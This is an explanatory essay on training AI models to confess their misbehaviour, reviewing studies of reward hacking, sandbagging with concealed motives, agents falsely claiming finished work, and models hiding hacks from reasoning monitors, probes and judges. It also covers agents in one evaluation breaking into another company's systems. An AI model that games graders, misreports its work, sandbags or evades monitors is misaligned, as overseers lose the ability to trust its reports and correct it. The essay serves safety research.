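*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an extreme case of reward hacking. Before reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 69.5% of a model's answers, although only 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of training, it accepted 99.4%, although only 2.2% were correct, so a developer who saw only the scores would have thought the model was almost perfect. This rate is not typical, because the model was already fooling the grader often at the start.

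### A second output with its own reward

Barak and colleagues compare OpenAI's method to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained. Training follows these steps:

1. The model answers a task, and a grader scores the answer on qualities such as correctness, style and safety.
2. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer and not the user, asks the model for a confession about that answer.
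3. The model lists every instruction and goal that the answer should have satisfied, including unstated ones, and assesses whether it satisfied each. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgment calls.
4. A separate judge scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are all there.
5. Training uses the judge's score to adjust only how the model confesses. The main answer keeps its original score.

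Suppose an answer earns 1 point if it passes the tests, and a confession earns 1 point if the judge accepts it as honest. A model that hacks the tests gets 2 points if it convincingly admits hacking, and 1 if it denies hacking and the judge catches the lie. This is like giving the doctor in the earlier examples immunity plus a bonus for reporting.

The judge doesn't need to know whether the main answer was right, so developers can request confessions in ordinary training tasks, not just in tests designed to tempt the model. OpenAI points out that if the judge did know, the developer could penalize the violation directly and would not need a confession. However, the judge rewards confessions that look honest to it, and a model that can fool one grader might fool another.

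### When honesty is the easier way to earn the reward

Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually easier than fooling the judge, though they don't claim that the judge is impossible to fool. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance. Training will favor the hack. Suppose also that a false denial would fool the confession judge half the time. If the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than lying, so training will favor honesty in the confession.

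They give two reasons to expect true confessions to succeed. A model that deliberately hacked a test can show exactly how it did so, which is much easier than solving the original problem. The judge's job is also easier, because it only has to check the fault the model points out instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

The 50% threshold applies only to the example. In general, honesty is the better strategy only if the judge accepts true confessions more often than false denials. If a flaw is so well hidden that the judge accepts 95% of denials, it must accept more than 95% of true confessions. Hospitals have the same difficulty with errors made in private. The model isn't penalized for confessing, though, so even a small advantage for the truth may be enough.

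Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar condition without using a confession channel. In one of their tasks, a small model had to say whether a computer program was correct or buggy. An answer of "correct" always earned a reward *b*, even if the program was buggy. An answer of "buggy" earned a reward *r*, but only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail. If the model could find such an input with probability *p*, honesty about a buggy program paid more on average when:

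*p* × *r* > *b*

One model found a working input about 73.5% of the time before reinforcement learning, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*. Across seven settings, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, most runs that started well below the threshold ended with honesty below 20%, but no run that started above the threshold did.

Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model got better at proving its honest answers before it stopped giving them. In four runs of a logic task, honesty fell, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. When the researchers gave the same average reward at random, without checking the proofs, honesty collapsed in all four runs. This suggests that a confession judge must check the evidence, because rewarding confessions does little good if a bad one gets the same reward as a good one.

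When the reward for honesty was very large, with *p* × *r* at three times *b*, it led two models to call about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer could make the same mistake with confessions by rewarding an admission more than an accurate statement that nothing went wrong. OpenAI's judge scores the accuracy of both, which should help prevent false confessions.

### The word-count experiment and the gain from training

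The best evidence for OpenAI's argument is the word-count experiment, in which a model's confessions became more accurate even as it learned to fool the judge that graded its answers. The judge that graded the confessions was just as bad at counting words, so the model could have fooled it too.

In one example, the model had to write a letter from a chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure, but it printed the required numbers anyway. In the confession, it marked the word-count instruction as not satisfied and pointed out that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. Because the confession identified a specific sentence, even a judge that counts badly could check it.

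That confession includes what the user most needs to know, that the counts are wrong. But it presents the printed numbers as part of a failed attempt to follow the instruction and leaves out that they made the answer look correct to a careless reader.

OpenAI also tested a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all answers, so it doesn't directly give the share of misbehavior that the model didn't confess. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in only 10%. The failure disclosure rate, the share of failures that the model admits, is more informative because it doesn't improve just because failures are rare.

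In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. A separate model, told which misbehavior each test targeted, sorted the confessions into five groups. The most complete confessions identified an instruction the model had broken and gave the misbehavior as the reason. Others mentioned the misbehavior elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about it, left it out or denied it.

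Training substantially increased the share of complete confessions among answers with misbehavior. Much of the gain came from cases where the model would previously have said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. Training changed little among answers without misbehavior, because the model already rarely made false confessions. So the training seems to have made the model more candid, not just more inclined to accuse itself.

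One test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, appeared to show the opposite result. The model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, so it had a reason to give wrong answers. After training, fewer of its confessions counted as complete. Barak and colleagues read the confessions and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving incorrect answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

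This omission is more serious than "borderline" suggests. Motive distinguishes sandbagging from an ordinary mistake, so a developer who learns only that some answers were wrong may conclude that the model lacks ability.

### What a model cannot confess

Rewarding honesty does little about failures caused by confusion, when the instructions are ambiguous or the model doesn't realize it has made a mistake. Such failures accounted for almost all the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests. Like hospital staff, a model can't report errors it doesn't notice. If it unknowingly uses the wrong formula and the judge also misses the error, a confession that claims full compliance will earn full marks.

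*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found the same limit in AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as search engines and databases. When the input stated that a tool had failed, the agents reported the failure. They invented results mostly when they had to work out for themselves that something had gone wrong. In such cases, clear error messages may improve honesty more than better confessions would.

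A confession may also miss problems because the model reports on the goals it lists, and those goals may not cover everything that went wrong. For example, an agent might build a working website but copy customer records to an insecure server. If its list covers only the site's design and function, it can truthfully report that it met every goal. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions may miss such "unknown unknowns".

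They suggest that developers also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which isn't limited to a fixed list. When they gave a monitoring system confessions instead of the chain of thought, it often did worse at detecting what had influenced an answer, though confessions helped in some tests. Those tests mostly measured the influence of hints and biases, which a confession about broken instructions is unlikely to mention. One advantage of confessions is that they worked even when the model wrote no chain of thought.

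### What agents report without confession training

Confession training would add little if models already reported their failures. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by asking agents to review sets of files and describe how much they had covered. They then checked each agent's claims against a record of its actions, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

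In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%) with 12 models, the agents did not cover all the files. The table shows what they told the user in those runs.

| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed to have read everything | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Claude Opus 5 admitted that 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews were incomplete, while GPT-5.6-luna admitted this for 3 of its 78. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file.

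The results were similar when agents failed at a task altogether. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that announced when they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. These studies show that a user can't rely on an agent's ordinary final message to reveal a failure. Comparing their results with OpenAI's doesn't measure the effect of confession training, because the tasks and models were different.

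A simpler alternative is to request a separate report without training the model to write one. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tried this with GPT-5.6-sol. The model read logs in which an agent had requested new data that never arrived. The model then answered a question that only the missing data could settle. It could spot the problem, since it answered yes for all 110 logs when Rocchia asked directly whether any data was missing.

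In 100 of those logs, the model's ordinary answers left out the problem 73 times. Rocchia then asked the model to add a structured record with a section for unresolved issues. The model mentioned the missing data in both the answer and the record in 30 cases, and in neither in the other 70. In 70 of the 100 records, it declared that nothing was unresolved.

The separate record therefore disclosed no problems that the answer had left out. OpenAI's confessions differ in that the model writes them after the answer, in response to a new request, and has learned to write them by being rewarded for honesty. Rocchia's experiment can't show which of these differences matters, and it used only one model and one kind of problem. Adding "Be honest in your response" had a larger effect than the structured record, cutting the number of answers that left out the problem from 73 to 9. But most of the answers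 that did mention the problem still used the old data and only added a caveat.

### The same training, very different disclosure

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied what happens to disclosure when training neither rewards nor forbids it. Their main task gave models arithmetic puzzles, such as making 10 from 3, 5, 18 and 19, using each number once. One solution is 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)).

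In one experiment, a small model first learned to solve puzzles and to say so when it couldn't. It then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and this stage was repeated 20 times with different random choices. Across these runs, the final share of puzzles solved ranged from 34.0% to 49.0%, while the final failure disclosure rate ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%.

After reinforcement learning, the models' average disclosure rate fell slightly, from 67.7% to 62.8%, but half the runs ended above the starting level. Disclosure also became harder for developers to predict, because two models with the same training recipe and similar scores can differ greatly in how often they tell users about their failures.

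The pattern also appeared in other models and tasks:

| Model and task | Runs | Failure disclosure rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B, arithmetic | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0–98.6% | 46.0–61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 19 | 0–77.0% | 15.0–56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, arithmetic, with an instruction to report failures | 8 | 5.6–62.8% | 30.2–61.9% |

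In the two larger models, puzzle-solving ability also varied a lot, so the contrast is weaker. The figures for the largest model come from a cautious method of detecting disclosure; a broader method gave a range of 17.3% to 100%. Small experiments with some other models, including Gemma and Phi, did not find such wide variation.

Tiny changes could greatly alter disclosure. In one test, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly altered the rounding. Across six groupings, disclosure ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. In another, they saved a half-trained model and continued its training ten times with different random samples. In the most variable of eight such tests, final disclosure ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%.

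The likely reason is that the reward barely constrained disclosure. To check this, the researchers taught models to say "Thanks for the question" with no rule about when to say it. After reinforcement learning, how often the models said it ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When the researchers tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. This gives some reason to hope that explicitly rewarding honest reports, as a confession channel does, would make disclosure steadier.

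Punishing failure can also discourage admissions directly. When a model fails a puzzle, training makes the whole response less likely, including the sentence admitting the failure. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, Feng and colleagues exempted that sentence from the penalty, and disclosure rose by an average of 19 percentage points. OpenAI's method similarly scores the confession separately from the answer. But in later experiments, exempting the admission did not reliably reduce the variation between runs.

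Comparing one model trained with a disclosure method to one trained without it can mislead. In the 20 main runs, the standard deviation of the disclosure rate was about 19 percentage points. With that much variation, the two models' rates would differ by 26 points or more about a third of the time even if the method had no effect. Models trained to confess may vary less, but researchers would have to train several to find out.

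### Anchoring a model to its earlier behavior

Feng and colleagues found that they could make disclosure more consistent without rewarding it. Their method, reference anchoring, penalizes the model for drifting away from the way it responded before reinforcement learning. In simplified form, training maximizes:

task reward − β × drift from the starting model

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. In the version they preferred, the penalty applies only to failed answers in the correct format, so the model can still change how it writes successful ones.

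On the arithmetic task, anchoring cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 18.9 to 8.9 points. Some of this reduction came from slower learning, since a model that changes less has less opportunity to drift. But unanchored models that had reached the same average solve rate as the anchored ones had a standard deviation of 13.9 points, so anchoring still reduced the variation by about a third.

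The small models became worse at their tasks. The solve rate fell by about 8 points on the shortest-path task. On the arithmetic task, anchoring only the reasoning in failed answers steadied disclosure about as well as the full method, but the solve rate fell by about 6 points. Anchoring only the text around the admission had no detectable effect. Steady disclosure therefore depends on keeping the reasoning stable, but the model needs to change its reasoning to get better at the task, which may explain the lower solve rates.

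With anchoring, the standard deviation of the larger Qwen2.5-7B model's disclosure rate fell from 28 to 9 percentage points, and the model solved about 7 points more of the test puzzles. The share of failures it falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%. These results come from one model on one task, so they don't show that the drawback disappears in larger models.

Anchoring preserves the model's earlier behavior, so a model that rarely admits failure will tend to stay that way. A direct reward can increase disclosure, but only if the model already discloses sometimes, because training can reinforce only what the model writes. If the model writes eight answers per task and admits failure in 1% of them, about 8% of tasks will produce an admission to reward. If it admits failure in 0.01% of answers, fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks will. A developer should therefore add the reward before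 admissions disappear.

### What models say about their own habits

A confession concerns a particular answer, which the model can still see as it writes the confession. Developers might also want to ask a model how it usually behaves, since testing it in every situation is expensive, but models are much less reliable when answering that question.

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed models on 86 everyday tasks and classified 23 of their habits, such as when they asked the user questions and how they handled conflicting requirements. It then gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice questionnaire about the same habits. On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behavior for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reached 69.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, at 34.8%, did barely better than chance.

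Even a correct self-report may not come from self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behavior (0.04). When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated slightly better with their own behavior, at 0.28. The models seemed to be describing a typical AI system rather than themselves.

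The models' predictions of harmful behavior were also 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Training a model on records of its own behavior improved some of its predictions but also changed its behavior, so the predictions partly described how it behaved before the training.

These findings don't undermine confessions about a specific answer, because the model can look back at what it wrote. They suggest that developers should ask the model what it did on each of many tasks and count the answers, rather than ask it what it tends to do.

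### Training models to reveal hidden behavior

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to improve models' self-reports of learned behavior. They gave hundreds of models known habits, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model, to make each model describe its habit. They tested the adapter on 56 other models that had learned a hidden behavior and had also learned not to admit it.

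With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behavior correctly at least once. This figure overstates the adapter's usefulness to an auditor, who doesn't know which of a model's many statements are true. An automated investigator using the adapter named the behavior within ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next best tool.

With the adapter, models also disclosed their behavior more readily than their motives. One model had learned to exploit 52 known biases in a grader. It admitted to 16 of them with the adapter and only 2 without it, but it never disclosed its underlying aim of getting high scores. Similarly, OpenAI's model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit that it was sandbagging.

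False confessions are a bigger problem with Shenoy and colleagues' adapter than in OpenAI's tests. In one experiment, models with the adapter claimed to have sandbagged in 33.0% of responses when they had, and comparable models did so in 15.8% of responses when they had not. If one model in 20 sandbagged, about nine in ten of these claims would be false. An auditor could do better by asking each model many questions and looking for an unusually high rate of claims.

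Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that where this kind of adapter failed, it made models falsely report behaviors more than 95% of the time. They instead trained a separate adapter for each model from that model's own training data. These adapters detected all seven hidden behaviors tested and made false reports about half as often, but the method works only if the auditor has the training data.

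In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), confession rates also varied greatly with the wording of the prompt, and a comparison model that had learned no hidden behavior still produced a specific and alarming confession. Pressing a model for an admission may therefore produce a false one.

In *Split Personality Training* (2026), the developer attaches an adapter only after the model has finished its main answer, and the model then writes an honest review of that answer. Because the adapter is off while the model does its main work, training the reviewer cannot change how the model behaves. OpenAI's method doesn't guarantee this, because it trains the same weights to write both the answer and the confession.

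## Whether free confession makes an AI model misbehave more

A model with a confession channel keeps the reward for its main answer even if it then admits to cheating. This resembles the immunity that led the doctor in the earlier examples to stop double-checking, except that immunity removed a penalty the doctor would otherwise have faced, and a confession channel need not remove any. Whether the channel encourages misbehavior depends mostly on whether the reward for confessing affects how the model learns to write its main answers. OpenAI's method keeps that reward separate from the training of main answers, but the company's accounts include no figures for the effect on misbehavior.

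### What researchers have measured

The obvious experiment is to train two versions of a model on the same tasks, with and without a confession channel, and compare how often their main answers break the rules. OpenAI trained a control model without the channel, but didn't report in its announcement how often either version misbehaved. Barak and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison of the confessions, but not the answers.

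Both accounts describe confessions as a way to report misbehavior. OpenAI writes that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it". That is the method's purpose, but using it could still raise or lower the rate of misbehavior.

In the word-count experiment, the model cheated more as its confessions became more accurate. This increase may not be moral hazard, because the weak judge would have rewarded cheating even without a confession channel. Only a second run with the same judge and no confessions could show whether the channel made the cheating worse.

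In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) found that teaching agents to flag their own misbehavior made it visible but did not stop it. However, the agents learned by imitating examples, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model is rewarded for confessing.

The best controlled evidence concerns reports of faulty tests rather than confessions. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) gave coding agents nine problems with faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its code or by editing the tests. Some agents had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both. None received extra training. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition,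 giving 360 runs per condition.

| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| No tool or policy | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

Cheating fell by more than a third when agents were given only the reporting tool, the opposite of what we would expect if having somewhere to report encouraged cheating. Agents that filed a report almost never cheated in the same run. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with the tool alone than with no intervention, but 45 runs per condition are too few to conclude much about a single model. Baseline cheating rates also ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across problems, so another set of problems could give quite different averages.

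An agent in this experiment could report the fault instead of cheating, whereas a model in OpenAI's scheme confesses after it has cheated. So the result is reassuring about reporting tools in general, but it is little evidence about the effect of letting a model keep the reward for a hack.

### Why separate rewards leave the incentive unchanged

In the earlier coding problem, hacking passes the tests 50% of the time and honest work passes 10% of the time, so training favors hacking even without a confession channel. Adding the channel changes neither pass rate, as long as the confession reward trains only the confession. OpenAI states that confession rewards "never influence the reward for the main answer".

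Immunity cut the doctor's expected penalty for an error from 50 to 0. But a grader that catches half of a model's hacks on its own will still catch half after the model starts to confess. Unless the developer waives the penalty for those hacks, the model's expected reward for hacking stays the same.

The developer gives up the chance to penalize hacks that only a confession revealed, but without the confession channel it would not have known about them.

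### How pooled rewards could favor hacking

The result can change if a developer adds the two rewards together and uses the total to train both the answer and the confession. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration:

| Approach | Task reward | Confession reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Honest work | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.20 |

With separate rewards, training favors honest work, which gets a reward of 0.35 compared with 0.30 for hacking. Pooling the rewards brings the totals to 1.20 for honest work and 1.25 for hacking, so training favors hacking. The model would then be learning to hack because hacks are easier to confess.

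An honest attempt could plausibly earn a lower confession reward than a deliberate hack. Barak and colleagues argue that a deliberate hack is easy to prove, but a model that honestly attempted a hard problem may not know whether its program handles every input, so its assessment is more likely to be wrong.

Pooling favors hacking only if hacking gains more on the confession than it loses on the task. In the example, it gains 0.10 and loses 0.05. If the confession counted for half as much, the two would tie, and with any smaller weight honest work would win. Pooling can also discourage hacking. If honest work earned 0.95 for its confession and hacking earned 0.85, honest work's lead would grow from 0.05 to 0.15.

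### Ways that confessions could still affect answers

Developers have to keep the reward for the answer separate from the reward for the confession. In the puzzle experiments by Feng and colleagues, the penalty for a wrong answer also applied to the sentence admitting it. Conversely, a reward for confessing could apply to the main answer if the training software treated the answer and the confession as a single response.

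Even when the answer and the confession are rewarded completely separately, the same model weights produce both, so training one can change the other. A model that practices spotting broken instructions might break fewer of them, but often describing hacks might also make it more likely to think of them. The published results on confessions don't show which effect is larger, or whether either is large enough to matter.

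A developer who goes further and stops penalizing failed answers may also make the model less capable. When Feng and colleagues entirely removed the training penalty for failures, their models did worse at the task, probably because models learn what to avoid partly from low scores. A confession channel avoids this problem because an answer that the grader recognizes as failed still gets a low score.

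### Google's accidental penalty

Google has described what happened when candor did cost a model something. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The company's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model and found three changes:

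- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Shortcuts came up much less in the model's reasoning, but the model did not take fewer of them. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

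However, the 61% figure probably exaggerates how much the model hid. Suppose the model made 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks, but in less obvious language.

In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It doesn't show that the penalty caused more hacking, since models often hack more as training goes on.

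Written reasoning differs from a confession because the model produces it to solve the task and is not rewarded for its honesty. But penalizing confessions would create similar pressure, as would disciplining nurses for what they wrote in incident reports without ever checking what happened on the ward.

### What developers can do with a confession

A developer who learns about a hack can fix the task, remove the answer from the training data or penalize the model. Each choice affects later confessions differently.

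Fixing the task means closing the loophole, for example by moving the tests where the model can't edit them. The model keeps the reward for the confession and for the original hack, but the same hack earns nothing next time. Ordinary training rewards a confession based only on its own score, regardless of how it affects later tasks, so it doesn't teach the model to stay silent to protect a loophole. A model that understood its training and planned ahead might still have a reason to stay silent.

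Reports from models can help developers find these faults. In Gomez's experiment, the reporting tool raised the share of runs in which someone could learn of the defect by 10.1 percentage points, compared with monitoring alone. Agents' reports correctly identified the defect 99.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for concerns that the monitoring picked up.

Gomez describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents given tasks that were impossible as configured looked for workarounds and broke into another company's systems. The 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved accounted for 93% of what the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI has since proposed rewarding agents that identify a broken task and stop safely. Agents would earn that reward before any misbehavior, so they would not have to cheat to have something to report.

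Developers can also make honest work more rewarding. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on coding problems that it could pass by rewriting the test function. With hard problems and no monitoring, every training run ended in hacking, compared with 60% when easier problems were mixed in. The model presumably earned enough reward from correct solutions that hacking had less of an advantage.

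Removing the answer from the training data can make a model less likely to admit its hacks. Suppose a model hacks 100 times, admits it 90 times and denies it 10 times. If the developer discards the 90 admitted cases, confessions included, the only remaining examples of what to say after a hack are denials, and training will reinforce any that fooled the judge. The developer can avoid this by discarding only the answer and still rewarding the confession. But the 10 denied hacks still earn their full task reward, so training will gradually favor the kinds of hack that the model doesn't admit.

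Wong and colleagues saw a similar problem with monitors, which detect hacks without the model's cooperation. One kind, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity. The model learned to disguise that activity when the researchers penalized answers that the probe flagged, but not when they dropped those answers. Even with dropping, it still learned hacks that the probe missed. When the monitor was instead a language model that judged the answers, dropping answers worked no better than penalizing them.

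Penalties reduce hacking most directly, but they also create the strongest incentive to hide it. In the same experiments, light penalties did not stop the hacking. Heavier ones suppressed more of it, but under the harshest combination, the model broke down in 40% of runs and produced only incorrect answers. When the researchers penalized hacks that the judge caught, the model learned to make its hacks look legitimate. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test results rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly more likely to miss hacks with these features. Three other judges not used in training also became much less accurate.

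Penalizing confessed hacks could directly make the confessions less honest. Suppose the confession judge accepts 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials, and an accepted confession of either kind earns 1 point. A true admission earns 0.4 points more on average than a false denial. If the penalty for an admission is more than 0.4 points, and training counts it against the confession, the model will learn to lie.

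A small penalty for admitted hacks might be safe if the developer also checks for hidden ones. Suppose the developer thoroughly audits a fifth of all answers and deducts 1 point for each hack it finds that the model denied. A model that denies a hack then loses 0.2 points on average, so the developer could deduct 0.2 points for an admitted hack without making denial the better option. Like the fee for self-reporting described earlier, this penalty would not get the model to admit hacks that an audit can't detect.

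Alternatively, the developer could apply the penalty only to the main answer and keep rewarding the confession for honesty. A true confession would still earn the most reward, but the model's answers would change. Suppose a model recognizes and admits 80 of its 100 hacks. The penalty might cut those 80 to 8, while the hacks the model doesn't recognize grow from 20 to 40 because they still earn full reward. Total hacking would fall from 100 to 48, but the share the model could report would fall from 80% to 17%.

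This concern is realistic because confessions mostly miss failures that the model doesn't understand, and a model can learn to exploit a consistent blind spot like this. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, which a model can't exploit, and found that even one with 70% accuracy prevented hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been more accurate before training.

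Developers would therefore do best to use confessions mainly to fix tasks. If they also want to penalize hacks, they should rely on evidence that doesn't come from the confession.

### How far the medical comparison holds

Doctors usually gain little from an error. The careless doctor in the earlier example saved only 2 points of effort by not double-checking. A model that hacks a task can earn the full reward for completing it, and a confession channel lets it keep that reward after confessing. In this respect, a hack is more like the factory owner's choice of a profitable but polluting process than a nurse's misreading of a label. Incentives should therefore matter more for reward hacking than for most medical errors.

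The evidence on liability doesn't transfer well to AI confessions. The earlier estimate that a typical damage cap increases harm by between 0% and about 7% measures the effect of reducing an existing penalty. A confession channel with separate rewards leaves existing penalties unchanged, so the estimate gives no reason to expect more hacking. If a developer waived penalties for hacks it would have caught anyway, the evidence from medicine would be more relevant, but the estimate still wouldn't show how strongly a model would respond.

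People can sue a model's developer but not the model itself, so the developer's position is more like the hospital's. A record of confessions could become evidence in a lawsuit, and some hospitals already worry that counting harmful events will help plaintiffs' lawyers. A developer might also release a less reliable model on the grounds that it reports its own failures. That would also be a form of moral hazard, but in the company's decisions rather than the model's training.

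Most doctors want their patients to recover, and models can also have good habits. In the baseline condition of Gomez's experiment, agents could easily cheat but did not in about three quarters of runs. But reinforcement learning can erode such habits, as it did in every unmonitored run on the hard problems used by Wong and colleagues. A hospital that weakens a penalty can still rely on its doctors' consciences, while a developer has less reason to assume that a model's good habits will survive a reward that favors cheating.

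Training also repeats the same choice far more often than a medical career does. A doctor might disclose a few serious errors in a lifetime and never learn that the state has an apology law. In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, each run had 400 steps with 256 answers each, or about 102,000 answers. Training can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't know about the reward. Most doctors wouldn't notice the 0.05-point gap in the pooled example, but over that many answers it could determine what the model learns. A small leak between the two rewards is therefore a more serious flaw than a small gap in an apology law.

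AI developers can test whether protecting confessions causes harm much more easily than hospitals can. Hospitals that adopt a communication-and-resolution program (CRP) differ from those that don't, and a good study might need nearly 300 hospitals. A developer can give identical copies of one model the same tasks and change only the confession channel.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of its answers without the channel and 22% with it. By the formula used earlier for hospital patients, the developer would need about 6,500 answers from each version to detect the difference, which is few for an AI experiment. But two models trained in the same way can behave differently by chance, as Feng and colleagues found for disclosure, so the developer would have to train several copies of each version. If the misbehavior rate had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between copies, the developer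 could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points with ten copies of each version. Detecting the 2-point difference would take about 98 copies of each, which might be affordable only with small models.

The experiment should also include a third version with pooled rewards, on tasks where hacks are easier to confess than honest attempts. If the arithmetic above is right, hacking should increase in that version but not in the one with separate rewards. The developer would have to grade the answers with a check not used in training, because a model may have learned to fool the training judge.
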